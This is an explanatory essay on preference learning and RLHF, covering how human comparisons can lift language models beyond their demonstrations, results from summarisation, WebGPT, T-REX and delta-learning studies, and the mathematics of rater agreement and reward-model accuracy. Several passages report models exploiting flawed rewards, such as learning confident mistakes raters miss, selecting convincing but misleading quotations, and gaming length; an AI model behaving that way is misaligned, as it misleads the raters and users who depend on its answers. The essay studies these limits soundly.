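# How rater disagreement, time limits and label noise bound what preference learning can gain

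## How can comparisons teach a model to do better than its examples?

Preference learning means training a language model, a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, on people's choices between answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it a wide command of language and facts but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. They then adjust it on human data, a stage known as fine-tuning. The data are mainly demonstrations, which are answers people wrote for the model to imitate, and comparisons, in which a person called a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. The best-known method built on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant method of its kind.

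Many of the people at Meta who built Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, finished the project believing that comparisons had taught the models to write better than demonstrations could have (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). They had started out preferring demonstrations, because a demonstration supplies a whole worked answer, while a comparison supplies only a choice between two. It is at least possible for comparisons to teach more, because the two kinds of training do different things to a model.

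### Imitating demonstrations

To train a model on demonstrations, developers give it thousands of prompts with human-written answers and adjust it to assign a higher probability to each successive word of those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in this way, and hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

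This procedure rewards a model for resembling human writing, and that resemblance is only loosely tied to quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. The objective also pushes the model to put some probability on every demonstration, including the careless ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the general problem. If half of all people hold some misconception, a good model should represent that fact about people, but it should not assert the misconception half the time.

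Demonstrations are also limited by what people can do themselves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that they require someone who already knows roughly the best way to do the task, and that copying such a person does not typically lead to performance far above human level.

A model trained on demonstrations can still do better than the people who wrote them. Developers can have it always output its most probable next word instead of drawing words at random, which removes some of the rarer bad choices. Stiennon and colleagues did this in their final tests because it worked better. But going further and searching for the most probable text overall can produce repetition and other oddities. The most typical answer is also not necessarily the best one, and the demonstrations carry no labels showing which of them are good.

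### Learning from comparisons

The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a way to teach tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, without anyone steering it through the move or defining a good backflip in code. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair.

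With language models, the process starts with a policy, the model being trained to produce answers. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on demonstrations, so it begins near the level of the people who wrote them. They then have it produce two or more answers to the same prompt, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For Llama 2, raters wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was. Ouyang and colleagues gave each rater four to nine answers to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

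Stiennon and colleagues give an example from their work on summarising Reddit posts. A nervous young man asks for tips before his first date, when he and the girl will cycle to the beach. The summary from a model trained only on demonstrations mentions the date, the beach and his question about what to bring. The summary from a model trained on comparisons also mentions that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. A rater with the post in front of her can see in a few seconds which summary covers more, even if she could not have written the better one in the same number of words.

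Next, developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. They generally build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

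Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 73%, and if A scores three points higher, it gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the result.

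Developers train the reward model to give scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice, and they adjust the model to reduce the total. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. A single choice of B therefore pulls the scores closer together, but it takes many such choices to reverse their order.

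The formula already allows for some disagreement between raters. When two answers' scores differ by one point, it predicts that 27% of choices will favor the lower-scored answer. But it assumes that disagreement fades as the gap grows, and people also make mistakes on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues handled this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability can never exceed 95%. Pooling raters who want different things creates a deeper problem. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) accept that the formula is not a reasonable assumption for pooled raters but still use it for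 most of the paper, as is common in the field.

Once the reward model exists, it can stand in for the raters. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that adjusts a system by trial and error towards higher reward) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

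reward = score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one favoured kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose is important because a reward model only estimates what raters would choose, and its estimates get worse as the text gets less familiar. For the same reason, the Llama 2 team collected new comparisons every week on answers from the latest policy.

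Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For the policy that best balances score and penalty, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm in the formula above, plus a term that cancels when both answers share a prompt. Developers can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression and fit the policy to the comparisons.

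A model can improve on its demonstrations because its answers to the same prompt vary in quality. Comparisons identify the better answers, and training moves the model towards them, so that an answer it used to produce occasionally becomes the usual one. The next batch of answers then varies around a higher level. This is easiest to see in a simpler procedure that Touvron and colleagues used for most versions of their model. They drew several answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on it as though it were a demonstration. No one had to write an answer as good as the one selected, because the model wrote all the candidates and the raters only influenced the choice between them, through the reward model.

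### The claim that judging is easier than writing

Comparisons can teach a model to do better than its examples only if raters can recognise an improvement when they see one. The best-known statement of this idea is in the Llama 2 paper, under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision". Touvron and colleagues write that even proficient writers vary a lot, that a model trained on their demonstrations learns the poor work along with the good, and that its performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". They say comparisons help in two ways. People are arguably more consistent when they choose between answers than when they write them, so the reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores. People can also give useful feedback on answers better than any they could write, much as someone who cannot paint can appreciate and criticise a painting.

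The passage supports its point about bad answers better than its point about surpassing the best writers. Touvron and colleagues show the worst answers disappearing over successive versions of their model. They also checked 180 examples by hand and found that a model trained only on demonstrations often wrote about as well as the people who had supplied them, so they shifted effort to comparisons. That check shows only that a model can match those people. To argue that it can surpass them, they rely on the analogy with art and on other researchers' reports of models outdoing human annotators at certain tasks, though Stiennon and colleagues had by then found that raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones. Most people can tell a clumsy portrait from a good one, but it is much less clear that they can rank two good ones, which weakens the analogy.

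Five years earlier, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind stated the idea more cautiously, as an assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean less labour, fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notion of difficulty in computer science, where checking a solution can take far fewer steps than finding one. Leike and colleagues say the assumption fails when the whole answer is "yes" or "no", because the rater has to work out the answer to judge it. They think evaluation is easier again when the answer comes with an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically less work than devising one.

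Swamy and colleagues tested a version of the idea by training summarising models from the same comparisons in two ways. The first applied direct preference optimisation to the raters' choices. The second trained a reward model on those choices, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of them. The second method raised the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference, by 10 to 12 percentage points, even though it added no new human information. Their explanation is that a rule for recognising good summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, and so takes less data to learn. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries nearly as well as one of equal size.

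They then tried to make the advantage disappear. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly more complicated than judging one, the detour added about one point at best. It added nothing when they scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text (ROUGE-L), where any judge must in effect already know the right answer. This is decent evidence that the gap between judging and writing contributes to the advantage in training. But it concerns what is easier for a network to learn. The labels came from GPT-4o in the first experiment and ROUGE-L in the second, so the results are little evidence of how well people judge.

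When people do the rating, the claim assumes that they can tell which answer is better in the time they have. The early robot experiments easily met this condition, because contractors needed only three to five seconds to choose between two very short clips. Llama 2's raters had more to read. The conversation so far and a single answer averaged about 800 tokens, which takes a couple of minutes to read, and the rater then had to read the other answer. Comparisons also tend to get harder as a policy improves, because raters more often see two good answers that differ only in some detail, and Touvron and colleagues found that raters agreed less on similar pairs.

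Whether a model does better than its examples also depends on the standard used to judge it. Coyne separates three roles for a rater's choice. It can extend the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to decide, it can be evidence about some fact (including what the public thinks), or it can carry authority of its own because the raters represent the wider population. Designers can overrule a choice that is meant to extend their own judgement, but when raters speak for the public, a disagreement among them may be what the designers set out to record. It therefore makes sense to call a choice wrong only relative to some reference judgement, known as a gold label, such as the result of a software test or the verdict of an expert with no time limit.

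### What "ceiling" can mean

Raters' weak judgement limits preference learning. People often call this a ceiling, but the word refers to several different limits, and a flaw in the comparisons can cause one without the others.

The bound on preference learning may refer to measured accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of picking the worse answer on every pair, independently of the other raters. A perfect reward model would then match only 80% of their choices, because the other 20% would be the raters' mistakes.

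The limit may also be on how much a team can gain for a given budget. Raters' slips waste money because some wrong choices cancel right ones. A team that can afford 30,000 comparisons will get a worse reward model than if its raters had been more careful, though a larger budget can make up the difference.

Or it may refer to the quality a model could reach with unlimited data. Independent slips don't limit that quality in this example, because with enough choices on each pair the better answer always gets the majority. But suppose that on one pair in five, nearly every rater prefers a confident answer containing a mistake they don't have time to catch. The reward model could then match almost all of their choices, and its measured accuracy would look excellent. The policy would learn to write confident mistakes, and more comparisons from the same raters under the same conditions would only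 make it do so more reliably.

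## How far past human-written examples have comparisons taken models?

On some tasks, training on human comparisons has made language models better than the human writing they started from, by a margin that depends heavily on the quality of that writing. The clearest measurements come from 2019 to 2022, when researchers typically trained a model on demonstrations, then on human comparisons, and on little else afterwards. Current models are far stronger, but those experiments show more clearly what comparisons contributed.

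### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues started from about three million Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it. They filtered these down to 123,169, keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or word fragments) so that length would vary less. Some models learned only from these summaries, which served as demonstrations, while others then also learned from about 65,000 comparisons by paid raters.

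In the main test, raters compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the model's summary 43% of the time for a model with about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained only on demonstrations. That rose to 61% for a model a tenth of that size that had also learned from comparisons, and to about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter version. When raters gave summaries an overall mark out of seven, they gave full marks to 45% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 20% of those from its demonstration-only counterpart, and 23% of the human ones.

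Part of the gain came from length. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, which cover more, and the models learned to write close to the limit. When the team adjusted statistically for length, the larger model's win rate fell from about 70% to about 65%.

The human summaries were also fairly easy to beat. People had typed them at the end of Reddit posts, and in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), who include many of the same researchers, concede that these summaries "are often not good summaries of the original text". Human-written summaries of news articles can be weak too. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters scored an article's first three sentences higher than its human-written highlights, at 6.23 versus 5.54 out of seven. In the 20 cases of strong preference that they examined, the highlights left out a key point 13 times and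 included information that wasn't in the article 10 times.

The comparison with demonstration-only models is also uneven, because the human preference judgments took thousands of hours of paid, supervised work, while the Reddit summaries were free. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have required similar effort on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. So the gap between 43% and 61% could partly reflect careful labour, which might also have helped if spent on demonstrations.

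### An equal-effort test, and whole books

Wu and colleagues ran that fairer test a year later. The same trained raters wrote demonstrations and made comparisons for summaries of short passages, mostly from novels. A 6-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. The raters also made comparisons about three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations, so the advantage per hour of their time was even larger.

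This is better evidence than the Reddit win rates that models can learn something from comparisons that they don't learn from demonstrations. It also suggests spending on demonstrations first, then on comparisons once the model writes reasonably well.

Training with comparisons improved summaries of whole books but did not bring them up to human level. The system cut a book into passages, summarised each one, then summarised the summaries until only one remained. For the test, the team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models had not seen, and paid two people to read each book and write a summary. These readers then scored the models' summaries, and each other's, out of seven. The largest models, with 175 billion parameters, did significantly better with comparisons than with demonstrations alone. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and just over 15% scored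 five, but their average score was well below the human average.

One likely reason is that raters judged each step only against the text the model had received at that step. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. Errors like this accumulated as the system combined summaries, and the results often read as lists of events. A rater comparing two summaries of a passage has no way to tell which one keeps the details that will matter later in the book.

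### Answers with web search

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared their model with a stronger human baseline. They built a simple text browser that both people and GPT-3 could use to search the web, quote passages and answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward model. The people who wrote the demonstrations had the same tools as the model and followed instructions much like those the raters used.

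Raters preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. Against the highest-voted Reddit answers, the model won 69% of the time. The team considers the first result more meaningful, partly because many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies. The two tests also used different raters and instructions, but the gap between the results is another sign that a win rate depends as much on the opponent as on the model.

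Most of the improvement came from selection. The best model wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the demonstration-only model's 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model won only 58% of comparisons with the demonstration-only model, and adding it to selection brought little further benefit. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the best model's 68% win rate against the demonstration-only model and 56% against the human demonstrators would imply that the demonstration-only model won about 37% against the demonstrators. On that estimate, the model was worse than the demonstrators after imitation alone and became slightly better than them with the help of comparisons, though this required writing 64 answers to every question.

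Nakano and colleagues also found that carefully tuning the demonstration-only model closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning. Any reported gain from comparisons therefore depends on how carefully the baseline was tuned.

The model did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than plain GPT-3 but worse than people. The team made the model quote sources because raters had trouble spotting subtle made-up claims. But the team warns that this rewards a model for picking passages raters will find convincing, even when those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

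That warning applies to win rates in general. For both the Reddit summaries and the comparison with the demonstrators, the judges came from the same pool of raters whose choices had trained the reward model. A high win rate therefore shows that training moved the model towards what those raters approve of. It is evidence of quality only to the extent that their approval matches quality. A later section covers cases where it does not.

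### Beating a demonstrator when the true score is known

Video games avoid this problem because the game records a score. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used eight Atari games to test whether a program could learn to play well from ranked recordings of poor play. The method, T-REX, starts with recorded games ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign more total reward to clips from the higher-ranked recordings, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and a new game-playing program then trains to maximise that reward. In the main experiment, the demonstrations for each game were 12 recordings of a partly trained program, not of people, and the researchers hid the on-screen score from the reward network.

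T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. A method that imitated the same demonstrations scored below their average in every game. The published figures are the best average from three training runs, which inflates them somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain such large margins.

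The gains came when the learned reward kept rising with the true score beyond the range of the recordings, which did not always happen. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the reward network came to give higher rewards to long games than to winning ones. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored over 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The trained agent had happened to find a repeatable trick, absent from the recordings, of luring an enemy off the edge of the board. With recordings of human novices in five games, ranked by true score, T-REX significantly beat the best human in three.

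Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with incorrect rankings. In a simulated robot task, they repeatedly swapped neighbouring recordings in the ranking and found that T-REX performed well until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. These errors were mild because neighbours in a ranking tend to be close in quality. In a harsher test, crowd workers watched the Atari recordings in pairs and picked the better player. The team took the most common answer from six workers and discarded ties, but only 63% to 88% of the resulting choices were correct, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

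### Learning from two weak answers

T-REX had worked in games and simulated robots, where a network can learn what separates bad play from slightly better play. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ask whether a language model can improve in a similar way from pairs of weak answers. They hypothesize that some such pairs can improve the model even when the preferred answer is no better than what it already writes. Imitating that answer would not help and might do harm, but training the model to prefer it to a worse one can make the model better than either answer.

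They first tested this by counting bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, used an average of 5.9 per answer, and 4.4 after the team fine-tuned it on answers with three headings. When they instead used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, it used 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, the average hardly changed. The model evidently learned from the difference between the answers. The experiment also shows that this training can overshoot, because a comparison indicates the direction of change but not how far to go.

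In a second test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. Both controls changed the average in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but a gain of 0.4 points is too small to be strong evidence.

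The larger test was against Tülu 3, a leading openly published recipe for fine-tuning. Its developers had strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer 271,000 prompts, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score the answers to form pairs. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but used no strong models. One small model wrote every preferred answer, a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, and nobody checked which was better. In the best dataset built this way, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. The test's scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

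| Source of the preferred and rejected answers | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score of the 8B model after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, scored by GPT-4o | Several models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the expensive ones. But "weak" describes a model's average score, and a weak model can still be better than the starting model on some tests. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the starting model scored 31.2 before training and 42.6 after. Some of that gain may come from learning from a stronger model's answers. More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, so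 part of the total again reflects the judge's approval. The starting model gained less than a point on two tests of reasoning and reading comprehension where it was already far ahead of both Qwen models.

Other results fit the hypothesis better. On a test of following precise instructions, the same training raised the score from 71.3 to 78.6, although the model that wrote the preferred answers scored only 64.0. Training on the Llama pairs raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76.0 to 81.5, while the teacher model scored 75.7.

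To find out which differences help, Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter student model on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from one to five. Gains grew with the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, up to a gap of about 0.55, and then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further added little. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. During that training, the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers fell. The team suspects the student was learning to avoid both kinds of answer, even though both were better than its own.

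### Why a gap between two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by the matching weight in θ, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. An ideal set of weights θ\* classifies every input correctly. The accuracy of any other classifier depends only on the angle between its weights and θ\*. The cosine of that angle, α, is α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one.

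Both teachers label each input, and the student trains to make the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. On average, the student's weights therefore move in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r

where each teacher's weights have been scaled to length one. The part of v that points towards θ\* has size α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. The student starts to improve if

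(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in v)

The left side shrinks as the teachers become more alike or the student gets better. The right side grows when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does. An error that both teachers make to the same degree cancels out of v.

Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are then about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, which makes the left side about 0.10, so the overlap must be below about 0.12. When d is large, randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies satisfy the condition.

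The proof also requires small training steps, large batches and stopping before training goes on too long, when the student's weights end up pointing along v, including v's errors. The random choice of teachers is probably the assumption that transfers least well to language models, because they learn from much the same text and are likely to share misconceptions. If the student and the better teacher share a misconception that the worse teacher lacks, training on the teachers' differences will strengthen it.

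### Why newer gains are hard to credit to raters

No person judged any of the pairs in the delta learning experiments, and GPT-4o had scored the original Tülu 3 pairs. AI models now provide much of the feedback that paid raters gave in 2020. Developers also use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a mathematical answer matches a known solution or whether code passes its tests. These rewards can improve a model on problems that no rater could judge reliably.

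When a model from 2025 or 2026 outperforms the people who wrote its demonstrations, human comparisons are only one possible cause, alongside AI feedback, checkable rewards and a stronger starting model. Comparisons may also contribute indirectly, because an AI judge may have been trained on them and learned the raters' mistakes as well as their judgement. To measure how much human comparisons contributed, a developer would have to train the same starting model with and without them, using the same amount of human effort each time. Wu and colleagues came close to doing this in 2021, with a small model and passages from novels.

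## How often do raters agree, and how accurate can a reward model be?

When two people compare the same pair of answers, they usually choose the same one between 60% and 80% of the time. A reward model's accuracy can exceed this rate, because a second rater makes mistakes that a model can avoid. How much more accurate the model can be depends on whether raters are a little unsure about every pair, or evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest.

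### Reported agreement rates

Published agreement rates come from different tasks, and the differences can change the rate by 10 percentage points or more. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with two texts. One task was to continue a passage from a book as positively as possible, and another was to summarise a Reddit post. The main text says the researchers agreed with the raters 38% and 46% of the time. A fuller breakdown in the appendix gives the same figures as rates of agreement between raters, and the table below follows the appendix.

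These raters had to return comparisons quickly because the team was collecting them while the model trained. The team later concluded that data quality had limited its results. A year later Stiennon and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, sent out comparisons in large batches instead. They trained the raters, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the lowest performers. Their raters chose between two summaries, and the team measured agreement only on pairs where neither rater was indifferent.

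The AI company Anthropic supervised its raters much less closely, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. Its researchers picked crowd workers for the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. When they later compared their own choices with the crowd workers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. Agreement was this low even though the dataset excluded pairs on which the crowd worker expressed only the weakest preference. However, the researchers suspect that the roughly 320 comparisons behind this figure were unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on them than on the full test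 set.

Two papers show how much agreement depends on the question raters are asked. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) let people say that neither answer was significantly better. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement among crowd workers who judged helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference. The ± figures in the table are each paper's own margins.

| Source and task | Who was compared | Options | Ties | Agreement rate |
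|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive continuations | Two raters | 4 | No tie option | 38 ± 2% |
| | Researcher and rater | | | 44 ± 5% |
| | Two researchers | | | 62 ± 5% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 4 | No tie option | 46 ± 2% |
| | Researcher and rater | | | 38 ± 5% |
| | Two researchers | | | 61 ± 5% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries by one small model | Researcher and rater | 2 | Left out | 77 ± 2% |
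| | Two researchers | | | 73 ± 4% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Two raters | 2 | Left out | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Two raters who supplied training data | 2 | – | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| | Two raters who did not | | | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conversations | Researcher and crowd worker | 2 | None; weakest preferences left out | About 63% |
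| Zhou and colleagues, varied prompts | Two crowd workers | 2, or a tie | Half credit if one person marks a tie | 82% |
| | Researcher and crowd worker | | | 81% |
| | Two researchers | | | 78% |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Two crowd workers | 2 | – | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Two crowd workers | 2 | – | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Two crowd workers | 2 | – | 66.53% |

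The same raters can have very different agreement rates depending on how ties are treated. If two raters always agree on 44% of pairs, see no real difference on the other 56%, and have to choose, they agree on half of the toss-ups by chance, for an overall rate of 72%. If each can mark ties, and does so on half of the toss-ups while guessing on the rest, the rate rises to 79% under the scoring rule in *LIMA*. Leaving out every pair that either rater marked as a tie instead raises it to 88%. The high figures in *LIMA* therefore aren't good evidence of unusually consistent raters. They also rest on only 50 pairs, which gives a standard error of roughly five points, enough to account for the gap between 78% and 82%.

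The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that some disagreement is about priorities. A rater who gives one overall preference must decide how much safety is worth giving up for a more useful answer, and people weigh that differently. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately removes this source of disagreement from the labels, but developers must then weigh the two themselves. Ziegler and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with summaries. Their raters often had to choose between summaries that each had some flaw, and the researchers also found it hard to be consistent. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead, because two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

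Raters who agree more often aren't necessarily better raters. Ouyang and colleagues screened the people who supplied their training data, partly for skill at spotting harmful answers, but not the comparison group, which agreed more often. Professional expertise doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Industry professionals judging work for GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation covered in a later section, agreed 71% of the time.

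### Correcting for chance

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa or a related measure, which shows how far agreement exceeds what guessing would produce:

κ = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance)

Here A is the agreement rate, and A_chance is the rate two raters would reach if each chose at random, picking each option as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is most useful when one option is much more common than the others. For example, two raters who each mark 95% of answers as harmless at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be zero.

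Kappa is simpler to calculate for comparisons between two answers. If the answers appear in random order, each rater picks the first about half the time, so A_chance is 50% and kappa is 2A − 1. An agreement rate of 72% gives a kappa of 0.44, and 63% gives 0.26. With four options and a chance rate of 25%, the 61% agreement between Ziegler and colleagues' researchers gives about 0.48, the same as 74% agreement with two options. Their raters' 38% and 46% correspond to about 59% and 64% with two options. The conversion is rough, because picking the best of four often means choosing between the two closest answers, but it shows that the researchers in 2019 agreed with each other about as often as those in 2020 did. The 2019 raters agreed much less often than their successors, which is consistent with the later team's training and feedback having helped.

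### Which pairs divide raters

Agreement depends heavily on which answers people are comparing. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model after it had learned from comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of them. The easiest were between a summary from a model trained only on demonstrations and one written by the original poster, and researchers agreed on about 80% of those. Agreement between researchers and raters ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

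When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion probably raised agreement partly because one person pointed out something the other had missed. Some people may also have given way, and choices made after discussion are no longer independent.

In one hard case, a woman posts about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is struggling to organise her bridal party. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. It covers more of the post, but she never quite expresses the first of these doubts. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but omits most of her situation. Four raters chose the broader summary and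 three chose the accurate one. Their instructions were to consider both coverage and accuracy, with no fixed rule for trading one off against the other.

Stiennon and colleagues' figures also suggest that comparisons get harder as a policy improves. Two raters agreed 70.8% of the time on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. After the model had also learned from comparisons, they agreed 60.4% of the time, with a margin of nearly six points. Anthropic's researchers similarly found that their reward models became less accurate as they restricted the test to pairs in which both answers scored highly. They give three possible reasons: good answers may take more skill to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. If agreement drops during a project, the same raters may therefore be working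 just as carefully on closer pairs.

### What an agreement rate allows

To see what agreement implies for a reward model, take a single pair and let p be the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the first answer. Two independent raters both pick the first with probability p² and both pick the second with probability (1 − p)². Let d = |2p − 1| measure how lopsided the vote is, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Then

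chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + d²) / 2

The best way to predict one rater's choice is to name the answer that most raters prefer. This prediction is right with probability

chance of predicting one rater = max(p, 1 − p) = (1 + d) / 2

If the whole pool of raters split four to three on the wedding-dress summaries, two raters would agree 51% of the time, and the best possible prediction of one rater's choice would be right 57% of the time. On a pair that splits raters 83 to 17, two raters agree about 72% of the time, while a model that always predicts the majority choice is right 83% of the time. Two raters agree less often than the model is right because either rater can depart from the majority.

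Let E[ ] stand for the average over all pairs. The agreement rate A and the highest possible accuracy C are then

A = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

C = (1 + E[d]) / 2

Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so C is at least A. And since the average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d², C also has an upper bound:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

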